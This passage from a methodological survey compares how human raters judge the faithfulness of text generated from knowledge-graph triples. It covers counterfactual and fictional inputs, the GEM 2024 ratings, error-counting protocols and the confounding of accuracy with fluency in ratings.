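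*Improving User Controlled Table-To-Text Generation Robustness* (2023) follows Parikh and colleagues' set-up but defines a faithful sentence more narrowly, as one supported by the highlighted cells and the table's titles and other metadata. Suppose a table of astronauts has columns for birthplace, birth year and year of selection, and someone highlights only Alan Bean's birthplace and birth year. A sentence that mentions his selection by NASA in 1963 is faithful under Parikh and colleagues' 2020 rule, because the year is elsewhere in the table, but not under the 2023 rule. Percentages from the two studies are therefore not comparable.

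*Curriculum Learning for Cross-Lingual Data-to-Text Generation With Noisy Data* (2024) includes a compromise grade in its instructions for an LLM judge: a text is "mostly faithful" if it contains nothing unsupported but requires some background knowledge. "Alan Bean was born in the United States" would fit this grade, because a reader has to know that Texas is in the United States.

At the strict end, the 20 trained raters in *Towards Faithful Neural Table-to-Text Generation with Content-Matching Constraints* (2020) saw only the table and the text, and could accept only what the table stated or implied. They listed the entities in each text, then counted how many appeared in the table and how many of the table's entities appeared in the text. This method leaves less room for outside knowledge, but it can miss a wrong relation. "Alan Bean died in Wheeler, Texas, in 1932" would get full marks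 if the raters counted the year as an entity, because every name and number matches the table.

### Entity pages and open sources

Links to entity pages help annotators when a name could refer to several things. *WebIE* (2023) used such links in the reverse task, extracting triples from text. Crowdworkers checked about 21,000 triples against the sentences that a program had extracted them from. They were given each entity's Wikipedia title and a link to its Wikidata page so that they could first confirm that the program had identified the right person or place. They then judged whether the sentence implied the relation. They accepted 92.1% of the triples.

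In data-to-text evaluation, the same links would help a rater decide whether "Alan Dean" is a misspelling or another man. They would also lead to information about Bean's whole career, which the system may not have had as input. Raters who may use any source can check whether the text is true, as professional fact-checkers do. Even a small change in the scope of the evidence can affect the result. In *Beyond Chunk-Local Extraction* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), an LLM judged 84% of extracted triples correct given the source document, but 82% supported by the passages cited for them.

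The table below applies these options to two sentences about Bean. For both, the system's input is the same two triples, which give his birthplace and birth year.

| What the rater may use | "The astronaut Alan Bean was born in Wheeler, Texas, in 1932." | "Alan Bean, whom NASA selected in 1963, was born in Wheeler, Texas, in 1932." |
|---|---|---|
| The two triples | Unsupported addition | Unsupported addition |
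| The triples and a description, "American astronaut" | Supported | Unsupported addition |
| The triples and a reference that calls him an astronaut selected in 1963 | Supported | Supported |
| The triples and a link to his Wikidata page | Supported | Supported, if the page gives the year and the rater finds it |
| Any source | Supported | Supported |

The two sentences stay the same, but a system that often adds such details would appear unreliable under the first rule and almost flawless under the last. Only the first rule measures faithfulness in the strict sense. Raters can still see descriptions and links under that rule if the instructions allow them to use this material only to understand the triples, not as a further source of facts.

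### Asking raters to ignore what they know

Raters also bring outside knowledge to the task. Axelsson and Skantze asked crowdworkers to indicate, before submitting their answers, whether they understood that they were judging how well the text matched the input, not whether it was factually accurate. Three indicated that they did not, and the researchers discarded their ratings.

Under this instruction, a rater should accept Copilot's text about Apollo 12 even if they know that David Scott was not the commander. They should ignore what they know about the particular people and places, but they still need their knowledge of language and of relations, such as what "child" means in Wikidata.

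It is hard to check whether raters comply. Suppose the triple is (Barack_Obama, birthYear, 1961) and the text gives 1961 as the year of his birth. A rater who compares the text with the triple will give the same answer as one who relies on remembering when Obama was born. Researchers can tell these raters apart by changing the facts, because a rater who relies on memory will then have the wrong answer or none.

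Researchers have used two kinds of altered input alongside the true version:

| Version | How researchers make it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Factual | Take triples from the graph | (Barack_Obama, birthYear, 1961) |
| Counterfactual | Swap in real entities of the same type | (Lady_Gaga, birthYear, 1961) |
| Fictional | Have a language model invent names and values | (Wonyer_Lator, birthYear, 4397) |

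Altered facts also test the systems, since language models have learned a great deal about Obama and nothing about Wonyer Lator. Axelsson and Skantze were mainly interested in testing the systems, but this makes the results harder to interpret, because a change in ratings could come from the system, the raters or both.

### Present, absent or hallucinated

Axelsson and Skantze collected 70 small graphs from Wikidata, each with seven connected triples centred on a person. They made a counterfactual and a fictional version of each graph, giving 210 inputs and 1,470 triples in total. They rearranged the dates in the counterfactual graphs so that fewer people died before they were born. ChatGPT, running GPT-3.5, expressed the first triple in a sentence and then added the other six to the text.

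Three crowdworkers assessed each text. They rated its grammar and coherence on sliders, then chose one of three labels for every triple:

- **Present:** the text states this fact.
- **Absent:** the text does not mention it, which is an omission.
- **Hallucinated:** the text states something that goes against it, which is a contradiction.

Crowdworkers agreed on how to label the triples little more often than chance would predict. Axelsson and Skantze believed that most cases had an objective answer, so they discarded the crowdworkers' labels and annotated all the triples themselves. After low agreement in pilot tests, they also did their own count of the texts that contained extra information.

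| Version | Present | Absent | Hallucinated | Texts with added information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | 471 of 490 | 2 | 17 | 12 of 70 |
| Counterfactual | 470 of 490 | 8 | 12 | 10 of 70 |
| Fictional | 468 of 490 | 13 | 9 | 9 of 70 |

The number of triples that ChatGPT got wrong hardly changed between versions (19, 20 and 22), but the type of error did. When it made errors on true facts, it usually contradicted the triple, while with invented facts it more often left the triple out. A chi-squared test, which compares the counts with those expected if the version made no difference, gave p = 0.03. In follow-up tests, only the factual and fictional versions differed significantly. ChatGPT omitted more triples from the fictional graphs, and omissions made up a larger share of its errors there.

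These results depend on only 61 errors. The test also treats all 1,470 triples as independent, although each text is based on seven of them and one bad text could contain several errors. The differences in added information could easily be due to chance (p = 0.80). A recurring addition in all three versions was the unfounded statement that someone was "survived by" a spouse, child or parent.

Because the researchers made the final labels, the counts are better evidence about ChatGPT than about ordinary raters. The researchers also could not easily have labelled the texts blind, because invented names tend to reveal which version is fictional.

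In the crowd's slider ratings, which Axelsson and Skantze kept, average coherence was 72.0% for factual texts, 69.7% for counterfactual and 67.6% for fictional. Counterfactual texts were rated significantly less coherent than factual ones, after allowing for differences between raters. ChatGPT may have written them less well, but some counterfactual graphs made little sense themselves. In one, a person born in 1975 took part in a sporting event in 1970. A text faithful to that graph will seem incoherent however well it is written.

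### The GEM 2024 ratings

The Generation, Evaluation and Metrics (GEM) initiative, which organises shared tasks in text generation, ran a much larger test in its 2024 task, using the same three versions. *The 2024 GEM Shared Task on Multilingual Data-to-Text Generation* (Sedoc, Mille and colleagues, 2025) reports the human ratings for English and Spanish.

The inputs had two to seven triples. Half came from DBpedia, in the style of WebNLG, and half were new sets from Wikidata. For each version, the organisers sampled 180 inputs from each source, so a system that entered both halves had 360 texts rated per version and 1,080 overall. At least two trained crowdworkers rated each text on a seven-point scale for four criteria:

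- **No-omissions:** the text expresses every fact in the input triples.
- **No-additions:** the text states nothing beyond those facts.
- **Grammaticality:** the text has no grammatical or spelling errors.
- **Fluency:** the text flows well, reads easily and connects its parts naturally.

As in the 2023 WebNLG campaign, contradictions had no criterion of their own and could lower either accuracy score. In English, the organisers collected 15,689 ratings for each criterion. Six systems completed both halves of the task, and their accuracy scores were as follows (F = factual, C = counterfactual, Fi = fictional):

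| System | Method | No-omissions: F | C | Fi | No-additions: F | C | Fi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SaarLST | Rules and Mixtral-8x7B | 5.99 | 5.72 | 5.95 | 5.88 | 5.33 | 5.76 |
| DipInfo-UniTo | Rules and Mistral-7B | 5.63 | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.82 | 5.54 | 5.43 |
| RDFpyrealb | Rules only | 5.60 | 5.57 | 5.54 | 5.27 | 5.19 | 5.25 |
| DCU-NLG-PBN | Mistral-7B | 5.48 | 5.33 | 5.48 | 5.52 | 5.09 | 5.32 |
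| OSU CompLing | Llama2-7B | 4.99 | 4.74 | 4.47 | 4.91 | 4.49 | 4.28 |
| DCU-NLG-Small | Rules and a small T5 | 4.66 | 4.36 | 4.38 | 4.63 | 4.06 | 4.24 |

The five systems that use a language model lost an average of 0.20 points for no-omissions on counterfactual inputs and 0.18 on fictional ones. They lost more for no-additions, 0.45 and 0.35 points respectively. SaarLST's scores fell sharply on counterfactual inputs but only slightly on fictional ones, whereas OSU CompLing did worst on fictional ones.

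Scores for the writing itself also fell:

| System | Grammaticality: F | C | Fi | Fluency: F | C | Fi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SaarLST | 6.18 | 5.95 | 5.99 | 6.11 | 5.88 | 5.94 |
| DipInfo-UniTo | 6.07 | 5.81 | 5.68 | 5.97 | 5.74 | 5.62 |
| RDFpyrealb | 4.32 | 4.38 | 4.62 | 4.52 | 4.52 | 4.77 |
| DCU-NLG-PBN | 6.06 | 5.67 | 5.65 | 5.98 | 5.62 | 5.64 |
| OSU CompLing | 5.54 | 4.97 | 4.94 | 5.58 | 5.06 | 5.03 |
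| DCU-NLG-Small | 5.26 | 4.91 | 5.11 | 5.24 | 4.87 | 5.09 |

Three systems took part in Spanish, none of them purely rule-based. Counterfactual inputs again had the lowest average no-additions score, at 5.04, compared with 5.45 for factual inputs and 5.30 for fictional ones.

The organisers also had raters score 180 human-written WebNLG texts, for the factual DBpedia inputs only. These averaged 5.14 out of 7 for no-omissions, well below RDFpyrealb's 5.74 on the same inputs, although human texts had shared first rank for coverage in 2020. Sedoc and colleagues suggest that RDFpyrealb may have improved, or that raters now judge every text by the standard of the best current systems. The scores are therefore safer for comparing texts within this task than for estimating how many facts a system drops.

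### Worse texts or influenced raters?

The lower scores on altered facts have two possible explanations. Language models may write less accurately about unfamiliar or false statements, in which case the raters were right to give those texts lower scores. Or the texts may be just as good, and raters may dislike statements they know to be false or don't recognise.

RDFpyrealb is a useful comparison because it has no language model. Lapalme wrote its rules, which should treat (Lady_Gaga, birthYear, 1961) the same way as (Barack_Obama, birthYear, 1961). Its no-omissions score went from 5.60 to 5.57 and 5.54, and its no-additions score stayed within 0.08 points. If raters routinely marked down altered facts, these scores should have fallen as the other systems' did. This suggests that much of the other systems' decline came from their texts.

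Two other results support that reading. DCU-NLG-Small also starts from hand-written rules but then uses a small language model to paraphrase the output, and its scores did fall on altered facts. RDFpyrealb's scores also varied with the input. From the DBpedia half of the task to the Wikidata half, its average score for no omissions dropped from 5.72 to 5.42 and for no additions from 5.47 to 5.00, so raters were evidently willing to mark it down when its rules were applied to less familiar material.

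The comparison is still weak. It rests on one system, and the organisers tested for differences between systems on each version, not for changes in one system across versions. A change of 0.06 could be due to chance, and so could some of the smaller declines. DipInfo-UniTo, which does use a language model, had a no-omissions score almost as steady as RDFpyrealb's.

RDFpyrealb's texts were also unusual in having the lowest scores for grammar and fluency. Raters may read clumsy sentences more closely than smooth ones, so they might have checked RDFpyrealb's output against the triples while judging the more fluent systems partly from memory. RDFpyrealb's grammar score even rose from 4.32 on factual inputs to 4.62 on fictional ones, perhaps because the invented names fitted its rules better or because raters were more lenient with them. Raters' scores for accuracy and writing tended to move together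 in this task, so a better impression of the writing could have raised the accuracy scores enough to hide a small drop in accuracy.

More basically, raters' knowledge can affect their judgments in two opposite ways. It may lead them to reject a faithful statement that sounds false, which would lower scores on altered facts. It may also help them notice real errors. Someone who knows when Obama was born will spot a wrong year at once, but must consult the triples to catch a wrong year for Wonyer Lator. If raters miss more errors in fictional texts, they will score those texts too high, and the systems' decline will look smaller than it is. RDFpyrealb is useful for studying the first effect but much less so for the second, because it makes few errors for raters to miss.

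Axelsson and Skantze's results add to the doubt. They annotated ChatGPT's output themselves and found fewer contradictions and slightly fewer additions on altered graphs than on factual ones. GEM's raters gave worse no-additions scores to texts generated from altered inputs, and that criterion covers both kinds of error. The systems were different, so the results don't conflict directly, but crowdworkers may have seen additions where an expert with the triples would not. Sedoc and colleagues also found unusually high overlap scores on the counterfactual Wikidata inputs, where human ratings were low. They suspect a problem with the references, and say that such texts may be hard for people to write, to evaluate, or both.

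To separate these effects, researchers would need to keep the text fixed except for the names. They could take "Alan Bean was born in Wheeler, Texas, in 1932", make copies with counterfactual and fictional names in both the triples and the sentence, and have different raters judge each copy. Any difference in the scores would then come from the raters. Repeating this with a wrong year in every copy would show whether raters catch fewer errors when they cannot rely on memory.

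## Marking and counting individual errors

Some researchers ask people to find and count each error in a text, and often to mark the words responsible. They do this because a score such as 5 out of 7 for additions doesn't show which words a rater objected to, or whether the rater noticed a real error. Marking errors takes longer than giving a score, but anyone who doubts a rater's judgment can compare the marked words with the data.

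### Counting errors in short texts

Wang, Collins and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful Low-Resource Data-to-Text Generation through Cycle Training*, designed a set of counts for texts generated from triples. They were testing a training method that uses two models. One turns triples into text, the other turns text back into triples, and each learns by trying to recover what the other started from. To see which errors this reduced, they wanted something more objective and consistent than the 0-to-100 sliders of WebNLG 2020. Their annotators made three counts for each text:

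- **Factual errors:** For each relation the text tries to express, add one if the subject or object does not match the triples.
- **Hallucination errors:** Add one for each piece of information that is not in the triples and that a reader could not reasonably infer from them.
- **Information misses:** Add one for each triple whose relation the text does not try to express.

Factual errors, hallucination errors and information misses correspond to contradictions, unsupported additions and omissions, respectively, and their definitions separate them more clearly than the 2023 WebNLG questions did. A wrong birth year, for example, counts once, as a factual error. It isn't an information miss, because the text includes an attempt to express the relation, and it isn't a hallucination error, because the year contradicts a triple.

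Wang and colleagues also defined a reasonable inference as anything that appears in one of the human reference texts. For example, one triple gave the length of the ALCO RS-3 locomotive as 17068.8, with no unit. A text that said "millimeters" was acceptable because the references used that unit, while "meters" was a hallucination error. The rule is easy to apply, but, as in ToTTo's evaluation, the verdict depends partly on what the reference writers happened to include.

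Two experts independently annotated the same 204 texts. They marked the words in each factual or hallucination error, ticked the missing triples in a list, and then entered the counts. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.74 for factual errors, 0.69 for hallucination errors and 0.85 for information misses, where 1 is perfect agreement.

The texts came from three versions of the T5 language model and four data sets, including WebNLG. Wang and colleagues divided each count by the number of input triples, because a text that must express seven facts can contain more errors than a text that must express one. The table shows errors per 100 triples.

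| Training | Factual errors: all data | WebNLG | Hallucination errors: all data | WebNLG | Information misses: all data | WebNLG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 pairs of triples and text | 8.05 | 6.72 | 14.84 | 7.21 | 21.39 | 15.90 |
| 100 pairs, then cycle training | 0.49 | 0.00 | 2.57 | 1.47 | 3.36 | 1.82 |
| All available pairs | 2.08 | 0.00 | 11.48 | 6.72 | 8.46 | 10.29 |

On the combined data, cycle training produced the fewest errors of every kind, even fewer than training on all the available pairs. However, the samples are small; the figures appear to be averages over 17 texts for each model and data set. If so, the 1.47 for WebNLG represents a single hallucination error in a text with four triples. The large drop from the first row to the second is fairly convincing, but one or two texts could account for some of the smaller differences.

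Counting also leaves room for judgment. One input had five triples about the photographer Liselotte Grschebina, including that she was born in Karlsruhe and that Karlsruhe is in Germany. A model wrote that she "was born in Karlsruhe, Israel" and trained in Stuttgart. In their guidelines, Wang and colleagues count two information misses in this sentence, because "Karlsruhe, Israel" is a failed attempt to say which country the city is in. In their discussion of results, they count three misses and a factual error in the same sentence. They apparently counted the wrong country twice, which the definitions were supposed to prevent.

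### Thomson and Reiter's protocol

Thomson and Reiter (2020), in *A Gold Standard Methodology for Evaluating Accuracy in Data-To-Text Systems*, developed a much more laborious method for longer texts. They intended it as a gold standard for testing cheaper methods. The source data are basketball match statistics, such as each player's points and rebounds, rather than a knowledge graph. The match reports average 289 words and contain totals, comparisons and opinions that are not found in any single entry in the data.

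The annotators also judge whether a statement is true, rather than whether it is faithful to the input. Suppose a report says that the Phoenix Suns will play their next game in Boston, although the input contains nothing about future games. If the statement is true, the annotators don't mark an error. Thomson and Reiter chose this rule because they think it is closer to what users want, and because people who know basketball can check facts on familiar websites without consulting the input.

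The protocol has four steps:

1. **Screen the annotators.** Candidates mark a text whose errors the researchers already know, and they must find at least 70% of them. Of 18 candidates on Mechanical Turk, ten made no effort, four tried and failed, and four passed. Three of those four did the main task.
2. **Mark the errors.** Each annotator reads the whole report, checks it against the match statistics and other sources, and highlights every wrong word or phrase.
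3. **Classify and correct them.** The annotator gives each error a category and a correction, with an explanation if it would help.
4. **Combine the results.** The researchers merge the three sets of marks by majority opinion. They ignore trivial differences, such as whether someone highlighted "Boston Celtics" or "the Boston Celtics".

There are six error categories. Most of the examples below come from a text that Thomson and Reiter put together to illustrate the protocol. The text describes a game between the Memphis Grizzlies and the Suns.

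| Category | Example | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Number | The Grizzlies led "59-42" in the first half | The score was 46-52, so this counts as two errors |
| Name (including days of the week) | "Monday" | The game was on Wednesday |
| Word | The Grizzlies "out-scored" the Suns in the first half | The Suns scored more |
| Context | "Isaiah Thomas added 15 points", after a sentence about a Grizzlies player | He did score 15, but for the Suns |
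| Not checkable | He is averaging 19 points "on the season so far" | The usual sources do not give averages up to a particular date |
| Other | "run with the first - round win of the season" | The phrase makes no sense |

Annotators can often correct a false sentence in more than one way. In another of their examples, Lou Williams scored 14 points and had one rebound, while Solomon Hill scored 30 points and had six rebounds. The sentence "Lou Williams scored 30 points and had 6 rebounds" has two errors if the annotator corrects the numbers, but only one if they correct the name. Annotators must choose the correction with the fewest errors, so here they would mark the name.

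This rule is hard to apply when a sentence has many errors. One report credited a long list of statistics to "Dwyane Dragic", who does not exist. Two annotators took him to be Goran Dragic and marked seven errors, while the third took him to be Lou Williams and marked nine. Seven was correct under the rule, but annotators had to work through several possible versions of the sentence to find that answer.

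In the 2020 study, three annotators marked 21 reports, seven from each of three neural systems. They found 418 errors, about 20 per report:

- 184 number errors
- 105 name errors
- 80 word errors
- 19 context errors
- 6 statements they could not check
- 3 other errors
- 21 errors with no majority on the category

For 103 of the 397 errors that had a majority category, one of the three annotators had marked nothing. Thomson and Reiter looked at these cases and concluded that in most of them the annotator had missed a real error. Even careful, well-paid annotators overlook mistakes, which is a good reason to use more than one, although using five instead of three made little difference.

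Each annotator spent 20 to 30 minutes on a report and earned US$8 for it. With Amazon's fees, each report cost about US$30 to annotate, and it also took half an hour of the researchers' time. At that rate, annotating the roughly 3,000 texts in the WebNLG 2020 campaign would cost US$90,000, although those texts are far shorter and should take less time.

In *Evaluating factual accuracy in complex data-to-text*, Thomson, Reiter and Sundararajan later also examined mistakes by human authors. If professional writers make some errors too, a system's error count need not be judged against a standard of zero.

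### Cheaper methods in the 2021 shared task

Thomson and Reiter (2021), in *Generation Challenges*, describe a competition to find faster ways of detecting the same errors. Three annotators marked 90 basketball reports with the full protocol. When corrections were equally short, they chose between them in this order: name, number, word, context, other, not checkable. The organisers also told them to look back at no more than four earlier games. Four teams developed their methods on 60 of the annotated reports, and the organisers tested the methods on the other 30.

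A method's recall is the share of the errors marked by the annotators that it also found. Its precision is the share of the errors it reported that the annotators had also marked.

| Method | How it works | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laval University, program and person | A program highlights suspicious words, then one person marks the errors | 84.1% | 87.9% |
| Charles University and Pompeu Fabra University | A program writes true sentences from the data, and a language model compares the report with them | 69.1% | 75.6% |
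| National Institute of Japanese Literature | Rules check names and words, and a classifier works out what each number refers to | 52.3% | 49.4% |
| Laval University, program only | Rules and classifiers highlight suspicious words | 50.3% | 33.4% |
| Eurecom | A program extracts claims and looks them up in the data | 8.0% | 31.1% |

Adding one person to Laval's program greatly improved both figures. Thomson and Reiter say this was much quicker than the full protocol but do not report how long it took. The person helped most with errors that depend on meaning. The combined method found 75% of context errors, while no program found any. It also found 68% of word errors, compared with 36% for Laval's program alone. But for statements that annotators could not check, recall fell from 50% to 24%, so the person seems to have dismissed some correct warnings.

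Every fully automatic method missed the same 84 of the 622 errors in the test reports. Only 27 of these were simple mistakes, such as giving one player's statistics to another. Detecting most of the rest required a comparison or information about several players or games. One report, for example, had the Nets "out-scoring the Kings 28-28". Texts based on a few triples seldom need this kind of reasoning, so automatic methods might do better on them, but the shared task did not test that.

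### Marking errors in texts from Wikidata

Kasner and Dušek (2024), in *Beyond Reference-Based Metrics*, used a lighter form of error marking on data that included a knowledge graph, Wikidata. They collected new inputs from public sources, partly because language models might have seen the standard test sets during training. Each Wikidata input listed two to ten properties of a company, country, film or person. The other inputs covered weather, mobile phones, ice hockey and health statistics.

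Four language models wrote a text for each of 500 test inputs, 100 from each source. Llama 2, Mistral and Zephyr are open models, which anyone can download, and GPT-3.5 is a closed one. The annotators compared each text with the data and used four labels:

- **Incorrect:** The statement contradicts the data.
- **Not checkable:** The data do not allow the annotator to check the statement.
- **Misleading:** The statement gives a false impression in context.
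- **Other:** The text has another problem, such as poor grammar, repetition or irrelevant content.

Kasner and Dušek's annotators mark anything the input doesn't settle as "not checkable", which makes the label close in meaning to "unsupported addition". In Thomson and Reiter's protocol, annotators of basketball texts use the same label for facts that are too hard to look up.

The researchers hired 100 crowdworkers, each of whom marked 20 texts, so the 2,000 texts generally had one annotator each. These were the results for Wikidata:

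| Model | Incorrect, per text | Not checkable | Misleading | Other | All errors | Texts with an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 0.15 | 1.59 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 1.89 | 87% |
| Mistral | 0.10 | 0.72 | 0.13 | 0.38 | 1.33 | 67% |
| Zephyr | 0.09 | 0.72 | 0.12 | 0.36 | 1.29 | 66% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.05 | 0.36 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.52 | 38% |

All four models added unsupported facts far more often than they contradicted the data. The pattern was reversed on weather data, where Llama 2's forecasts averaged 4.27 incorrect statements and 2.23 that annotators could not check. Kasner and Dušek suggest that models tend to add information when the input is simple. In *Differences in Semantic Errors Made by Different Types of Data-to-text Systems*, Huidrom, Belz and Lorandi (2024) likewise found that systems based on large language models were particularly prone to adding superfluous content, while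 systems based on rules and templates made the fewest semantic errors overall.

The error rates themselves are out of date. *Finding Errors in LLM Outputs*, a set of lecture slides that revisits the study, reports better results with newer models and worse ones for languages other than English.

In one annotated example, Llama 2 described Driven Brands, an American company. Judging from the other models' texts, the input seems to have given little more than the company's industry and country. The annotator marked three passages as not checkable, including one in the list of the company's brands. The annotator did not mark the statements that the company was founded in 1996 and has its headquarters in Charlotte, but GPT-4, which Kasner and Dušek used as a second annotator, marked both. If the input was that short, the human error count for this text is too low.

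A second person annotated 100 of the texts. The correlation between the two annotators' error counts was only 0.36 for individual words or parts of words, 0.53 for whole texts and 0.85 for the averages of the five subject areas. The marks are therefore much better evidence of which kinds of data lead to errors than of exactly where the errors are in a text.

Later studies have been more selective about annotators. Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) required crowdworkers to pass a qualification test before marking data-to-text outputs about five sentences long, and the researchers annotated 12 outputs themselves as a check. Song, Efimov-Zhang and Gardent (2026), in *Cross-Domain, Multi-Task Data-to-Text Generation without In-Domain Training Data*, reused Kasner and Dušek's five subject areas but did not use crowdworkers. Three researchers marked each error, gave it one of four labels and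 counted the marks. Both teams wanted human annotations to compare with those of large language models.

### One faulty text under three methods

The differences between these methods are easiest to see on a single text. Suppose the input has three triples:

- (Alan Bean, birthPlace, Wheeler Texas)
- (Alan Bean, birthYear, 1932)
- (Alan Bean, selectedByNasa, 1963)

A system writes, "Alan Bean, a painter, was born in Wheeler, Texas, in 1942." The sentence contains a true but unsupported addition, a contradiction, and an omission.

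| Method | "a painter" | "1942" | NASA's selection of Bean | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Hallucination error, unless a reference text mentions it | Factual error | Information miss | 3 |
| Thomson and Reiter | No error, because it is true | Number error, corrected to 1932 | Not recorded | 1 |
| Kasner and Dušek | Not checkable | Incorrect | Not recorded | 2 |

Annotators can't highlight an omission, because the text has no words for it. Wang and colleagues have them tick the missing triple in the input instead, and Axelsson and Skantze's labels for each triple would also record it. Annotators can use Kasner and Dušek's "misleading" label for some partial omissions. In their example, a phone comes in black, blue and grey, but the description says only that it is available in black. An annotator can mark those words because they suggest that there is no other choice.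 The sentence about Bean omits that NASA selected him, but it has no words that an annotator could mark as misleading in this way.

If a system wrote only "Alan Bean was a painter", it would express none of its input. Thomson and Reiter's annotators would find no errors, and Kasner and Dušek's would find one. Wang and colleagues would count three information misses and one hallucination error.

A wrong name has the opposite effect. In "Alan Dean was born in Wheeler, Texas, in 1932 and joined NASA in 1963," Thomson and Reiter would count one name error, and Kasner and Dušek's annotators would presumably mark one incorrect name. Under Wang and colleagues' instructions, the sentence has three factual errors, because all three relations have the wrong subject. In one of their examples, "it" in a text about a Mexican dessert grammatically referred to the peso, and they counted an error for each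 of the two facts that followed. A reader who sees the error count without the marked words could therefore mistake one wrong name for several unrelated false statements.

### Cost and fair comparison

The table compares these methods with the WebNLG 2020 ratings. The cost for Kasner and Dušek is estimated from their hourly rate of £9 and the median time of 47 minutes for 20 texts, and excludes platform fees.

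| Method | Texts | People per text | Cost | What it records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebNLG 2020 ratings | About 3,000 | 3 | 15 or 20 US cents per person | Five scores |
| Wang and colleagues | 204 | 2 experts | Not reported | Type of error, words responsible, missing triples |
| Thomson and Reiter | 21 | 3 | About US$30 per text | Type of error, words responsible, correction |
| Kasner and Dušek | 2,000 | Usually 1 | About 35p per text | Type of error, words responsible |

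Length explains only part of the difference in cost. Thomson and Reiter's annotators covered roughly 12 words a minute, while Kasner and Dušek's covered about 40 words or parts of words. The basketball annotators had to look things up and write corrections, and three of them annotated each text. Much of that effort would be unnecessary for a text based on two or three triples, because the annotator can see the whole input at a glance.

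Text length also makes raw counts hard to compare. Llama 2's results on two kinds of input illustrate the problem:

| Measure | Weather | Wikidata |
|---|---|---|
| Average length (words or parts of words) | 166.7 | 38.5 |
| Errors per text | 7.24 | 1.89 |
| Errors per 100 words or parts of words | 4.3 | 4.9 |
| Texts with at least one error | 90% | 87% |

The weather forecasts had almost four times as many errors per text as the Wikidata texts, but after adjusting for length, the Wikidata texts had a slightly higher error rate. This didn't hold for Mistral, whose weather forecasts still had twice the error rate of its Wikidata texts. The share of texts with at least one error hides most of the difference in errors per text, because it counts a forecast with seven errors the same as a forecast with one.

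Dividing the number of errors by the number of triples, as Wang and colleagues do, works well for omissions because a text cannot omit more triples than the input contains. They describe all three of their normalised counts as the probability of an error per triple, but this doesn't suit hallucinations, because a system could add four facts when given one triple, a "probability" of 400%. Dividing hallucinations by the length of the text avoids this, but a system could then lower its error rate by padding the text with harmless words.

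A system can also reduce its error count by including less information. Song and colleagues therefore measured how much of the input each text covered, as well as its errors. A model they first trained on restaurant descriptions instead of WebNLG had competitive error counts in some of the simpler subject areas, but it covered substantially less of the data.

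## Whether raters separate accuracy from fluency

Raters may let the quality of the writing affect their accuracy scores. "Alan Bean he born Wheeler, Texas, and year 1932" expresses both triples about Bean's birth, so it should get full marks for accuracy, but a rater irritated by the grammar may mark it down on everything, including accuracy. "Alan Bean was born in Wheeler, Texas, in 1942" is fluent and should lose marks for the wrong year, but a rater who reads it with ease may never check the date.

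Separating accuracy from fluency matters most when researchers compare rule-based systems, which tend to produce accurate but clumsy text, with language models, which write well but sometimes add information that isn't in the graph. If raters give clumsy text lower marks for accuracy, the ratings will favour language models even on the questions meant to catch their errors. Accuracy can also affect fluency ratings, as when a rater who has noticed a wrong date calls a well-written sentence awkward.

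### The usual remedies

The easiest way to get raters to separate accuracy from fluency is to ask about each separately, as the WebNLG organisers did in 2020 with three criteria for facts and two for writing. But the same person scored a text on all five criteria on a single page, and could easily have formed a general opinion of it before moving the first slider.

Researchers can instead give each criterion its own task, often with different raters. Amaral and colleagues did this for their Wikidata sentences. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (Gehrmann, Clark and Sellam, 2022), a survey of evaluation methods, reports that separate tasks make the criteria less correlated but cost more.

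A third option is to hide the input while people judge fluency. *Evaluating the State-of-the-Art of End-to-End Natural Language Generation* (2019) describes the E2E NLG Challenge, a competition in which systems wrote about restaurants. Crowdworkers rated "naturalness" without seeing the data and "quality" with the data beside the text. They rated accuracy only as part of quality. Raters who can't see the triples can't lower a fluency score because the text gets them wrong, but clumsy wording can still affect an accuracy score, since raters have to read the text to check it against the triples.

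Researchers can train or screen raters with texts that fail on only one criterion. Castro Ferreira and colleagues included such texts in the WebNLG 2020 qualification test, where workers had to give a low score for the failed criterion. They also checked the ratings by hand afterwards for warning signs, such as identical scores for every criterion or low coverage scores for texts that left nothing out. They identified 21 bad annotators, who had submitted about a quarter of the English ratings, and replaced or removed those ratings. If they had kept them, the criteria would probably have looked more closely related than they were.

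### The RankME study

Novikova, Dušek and Rieser (2018), in *RankME*, tested whether separate collection helps. They took 100 restaurant descriptions from each of three neural systems and had three crowdworkers rate each one for three things:

- **Informativeness:** does the text give all the useful information in the input?
- **Naturalness:** could a native speaker have produced it?
- **Quality:** how good is it overall, counting grammar, fluency, adequacy and anything else that matters?

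In the first set-up, workers saw the input and rated all three criteria together. In the second, each criterion was a separate task, and workers judging naturalness did not see the input. The researchers tested both set-ups with three kinds of scale. The first was an ordinary six-point scale. The second was magnitude estimation, in which a reference sentence has a fixed score and the rater gives twice that score to a text that seems twice as good. The third, RankME, also uses magnitude estimation, but raters score competing texts relative to one another. The table gives the correlations between criteria, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

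| Criteria | Collected | Six-point scale | Magnitude estimation | RankME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naturalness and quality | Together | 0.54 | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| | Separately | −0.01 | −0.03 | −0.04 |
| Informativeness and quality | Together | 0.00 | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| | Separately | 0.54 | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| Informativeness and naturalness | Together | 0.15 | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| | Separately | −0.18 | −0.07 | −0.08 |

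Novikova and colleagues conclude that collecting ratings for each criterion separately minimises the correlation between criteria. The clearest drop is between naturalness and quality. But informativeness and naturalness, the pair relevant to accuracy and fluency, hardly correlated even when workers rated them together, so separate collection could reduce their correlation very little.

The drop to zero for quality is also a little strange, since the definition of quality includes fluency. Workers who could see the input seem to have judged quality mostly by content, which would make the quality score a second measure of accuracy.

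Low agreement between workers complicates the picture further. If two people rate the same text almost at random, their scores can't correlate with anything. The standard formula is:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of first score × reliability of second score)

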